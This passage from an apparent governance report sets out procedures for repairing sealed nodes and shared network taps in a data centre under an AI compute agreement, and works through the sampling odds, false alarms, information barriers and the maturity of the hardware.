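7. **Cable check and resealing.** The inspectors trace each reconnected cable by eye. Each side then adds its own seal to the rack.
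8. **Updated record.** Both sides sign an entry with the serial numbers, seal numbers, photographs and times, and each keeps a copy.
9. **Computing during the gap.** The operator declares what the rest of the rack calculated while it was open. The verifier checks a sample against the tap records and counts any unexplained time as possible undeclared computing.

The memory check works best before staff reconnect the node, because a connected node could fetch the right answers from a neighbour. Cankaya estimates that filling the volatile memory of a whole pod (perhaps a few hundred accelerators) would take tens of minutes, and filling its drives hours.

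Unexplained time adds up slowly if each repair affects only the failed node. If the verifier could not account for eight accelerators during a six-hour repair, it would count 48 unexplained accelerator-hours. At 625 such repairs a month, the total would be 30,000 accelerator-hours, or about 0.04 per cent of the 72 million available each month in a cluster of 100,000 accelerators. An agreement could tolerate that much and require an investigation if the total rose sharply.

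If each repair took an hour, two inspectors could attend about eight in a shift. The operator would need more teams to keep up with 21 repairs a day, so the verifier might send inspectors only to those near its own equipment. It could check the rest using camera footage and sampling.

### Replacing a failed network tap

A failed tap is harder to replace because neither side trusts the other to supply or install the new one. Cankaya's open questions include the secure installation of taps and their power supply. The next procedure is also a synthesis and is more speculative than the one for a node.

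1. **Closing the link.** If the hashes stop or fail to match, a switch that both sides have inspected closes the link automatically.
2. **Notice.** Each side tells the other when it received the last valid hash. The operator saves its copy of the traffic from around that time.
3. **Witnessed opening.** Nobody touches the tap until both sides are present. They photograph its seal, housing and cables before opening it.
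4. **Identity checks.** The verifier brings five identical taps. The operator picks one at random to install and another to take apart, so the verifier cannot know which tap will go into service.
5. **Test.** Both sides send known data through the new tap in each direction and compare its hashes with their own. They also interrupt its power to confirm that the link closes.
6. **Resealing and updated record.** Each side adds a seal. Both sign an entry with the tap's public key, the seal numbers and the time of its first hash.
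7. **Computing during the gap.** The pod may keep working while the link is closed, but its results have to stay inside until the verifier has rerun a sample. If the operator cannot explain the work, it wipes the pod's memory before the link reopens.
8. **Custody of the old tap.** Both sides examine it on site, because it may still contain the verifier's key and fragments of the operator's traffic. They then destroy its memory together.

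The link has to close automatically because a person who had to read an alarm and telephone the control room would probably be too late. At 100 gigabits per second, which Cankaya and colleagues describe as typical at the edge of a data centre, a 1-terabyte model could leave in 80 seconds.

Closing the link could also stop a pod of 256 accelerators, which would cost the operator $512 an hour at an assumed price of $2 per accelerator-hour. The operator could avoid most stoppages by installing two taps on each link. Cankaya already recommends building each tap from several simple devices with separate supply chains and comparing their results. If one device failed, the others could keep recording while staff replaced it, though the verifier would have to accept weaker cross-checking for a few hours.

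### Sampling completed repairs

Suppose the operator carries out 625 repairs in a bad month and uses six of them to break the agreement. After the work is finished, the verifier chooses 60 repairs at random and inspects them closely. The chance that all six violations escape the sample is

(565/625) × (564/624) × (563/623) × (562/622) × (561/621) × (560/620) ≈ 0.544

The verifier has a 45.6 per cent chance of finding at least one violation. Cankaya uses a simpler formula, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the share of violations and n the number of checks. It gives 43.9 per cent here because it allows the same repair to be picked twice, which inspectors would not do. If the operator repeats the violations every month for six months, the chance of catching it at least once rises to 1 − 0.544⁶, or 97.4 per cent.

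This assumes that the list includes every repair, the evidence survives until the inspection, inspectors always recognise a violation, and each month's sample is independent of the others. The table shows what happens if some of these assumptions change.

| Situation | One month | Six months |
|---|---|---|
| Six violations a month, all assumptions hold | 45.6% | 97.4% |
| Inspectors recognise only half the violations they examine | 26% | 83% |
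| One violation a month | 9.6% | 45% |
| Operator learns half the sample in advance | 27% | 85% |
| Operator learns the whole sample in advance | 0% | 0% |

An operator that knows the whole sample can hide its violations among the other 565 repairs. It might learn the sample from the inspectors' travel plans, or from a habit such as always checking the day shift. The verifier should therefore choose the sample only after the work is complete. Both sides could also adapt a method that Cankaya and colleagues use to generate random numbers in their tap. Each side commits to a secret number before both reveal their numbers. The combination determines the sample, so neither side can control the result alone.

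The operator must submit its list of repairs before this draw, so it cannot remove an awkward job afterwards. The verifier can compare the list with the camera records, since every rack opening should match a listed job. Drawing two repairs at the end of each day would give about the same monthly total, and the operator would not have to keep old parts for a month.

Random sampling is weak protection against a single serious violation, such as one altered tap or one hidden cable. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching it, the verifier would need to inspect 594 of the 625 repairs. The verifier should therefore attend every job on its own monitoring equipment and use random sampling only for ordinary nodes.

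### False alarms and legitimate secrets

A mismatch does not prove cheating. If an honest operator mistypes a serial number in one of every hundred repairs, a sample of 60 has about a 45 per cent chance of including at least one mistake, almost the same as the chance of catching the six deliberate violations. Over six months, the honest operator would almost certainly produce a mismatch too.

A verifier that treated every mismatch as a violation would soon destroy the agreement, but one that accepted every excuse could let a dishonest operator cheat. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. He proposes testing the system to learn which false alarms are normal, and agreeing beforehand on steps of increasing disclosure that end in a finding of error or malice, but he does not specify the steps.

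If a repair led to a mismatch, the two sides might begin by comparing the serial number with the photographs and the supplier's record. If that did not explain it, inspectors could open the node again and check its neighbours. The operator would then have to produce the stored traffic from the hours around the repair. As a last resort, the part would go to the neutral laboratory. Honest mistakes should appear all over the cluster, so mismatches concentrated around the taps would be more suspicious.

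The operator also has reasons to worry about these investigations. Harack and colleagues describe a tradeoff in which the transparency that proves compliance may also make a state less secure. Inspectors at an open rack could learn how the operator arranges its hardware or see a part that a competitor would like to copy. A verifier could also deliberately cause faults to gain access. Cankaya suggests agreeing on a limit for faults in the analysis equipment, beyond which they would count as suspicious. A similar limit could apply to taps.

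To limit what inspectors see, nuclear arms control researchers have built information barriers, devices that measure a warhead but show only a yes or no answer. Cankaya's examples are CIVET, which analyses detector data on simple hardware that both sides can inspect, and TRIS, which uses custom hardware to compare radiation readings. A similar device could compare a node's serial numbers with the record and report only whether they matched. It would have to be very simple because, according to Cankaya, three decades of work have not produced complex electronics that both sides in a nuclear treaty could trust.

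Camera footage is harder to protect. Giving a foreign government a live view of every repair could reveal far more than the agreement requires, and the SL5 draft would ban cameras from its most secure zones. The two sides could store encrypted footage on site and require both sides' keys to view it. Inspectors would watch only the repairs in their sample or those with an unexplained mismatch. Cankaya also suggests that the operator could require inspection teams with members from diverse backgrounds, who would watch one another as well as the equipment.

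### What people have built so far

Operators can already buy several of the parts, including chips that support attestation. Cankaya notes that the German exchange company Deutsche Börse uses 60 commercial devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic. But Deutsche Börse bought those devices itself, so it has no reason to suspect that a hostile state installed them.

Tamper-responsive enclosures also exist for small security devices. Petrie and Aarne found four products, from IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under the American FIPS 140 standard. An enclosure for accelerators would be much harder to build because it would have to remove up to 1,200 watts of heat from each chip. An early flexHEG prototype measures the power an accelerator uses, but it is far from a complete sealed system that technicians can maintain.

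The tap that both sides can check is still only a design, and it has been partly tested in software. Cankaya and colleagues ran a simulation at about 39 megabits per second, roughly 2,500 times slower than a 100-gigabit link. Other researchers have used a reprogrammed network switch to remove hidden signals from traffic at 100 gigabits per second, but they assumed that one trusted party controlled the switch. The British engineering company Amodo Design has begun experiments on wiping memory. The facility where both sides would check stored traffic, with separate processors for the operator, the verifier and a third party, remains a proposal.

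Estimates of how long the rest will take vary by method. Harack and colleagues think that verifying rules on data centre computing could be possible within a few years, given serious investment. Ansari is more cautious about mechanisms built into chips, citing an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then another four years for wide deployment. He finds that the mechanisms treaties most need are also the least mature.

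Methods that depend on people could start sooner. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programmes relatively simple, but doubt how well they would work against a state with loyal staff. Repair technicians would be good interviewees because they know which nodes really failed and who told them to move a cable. A state planning to cheat would probably give those jobs to its most loyal technicians, so the verifier should choose interviewees from the camera records, not from a list supplied by the operator.
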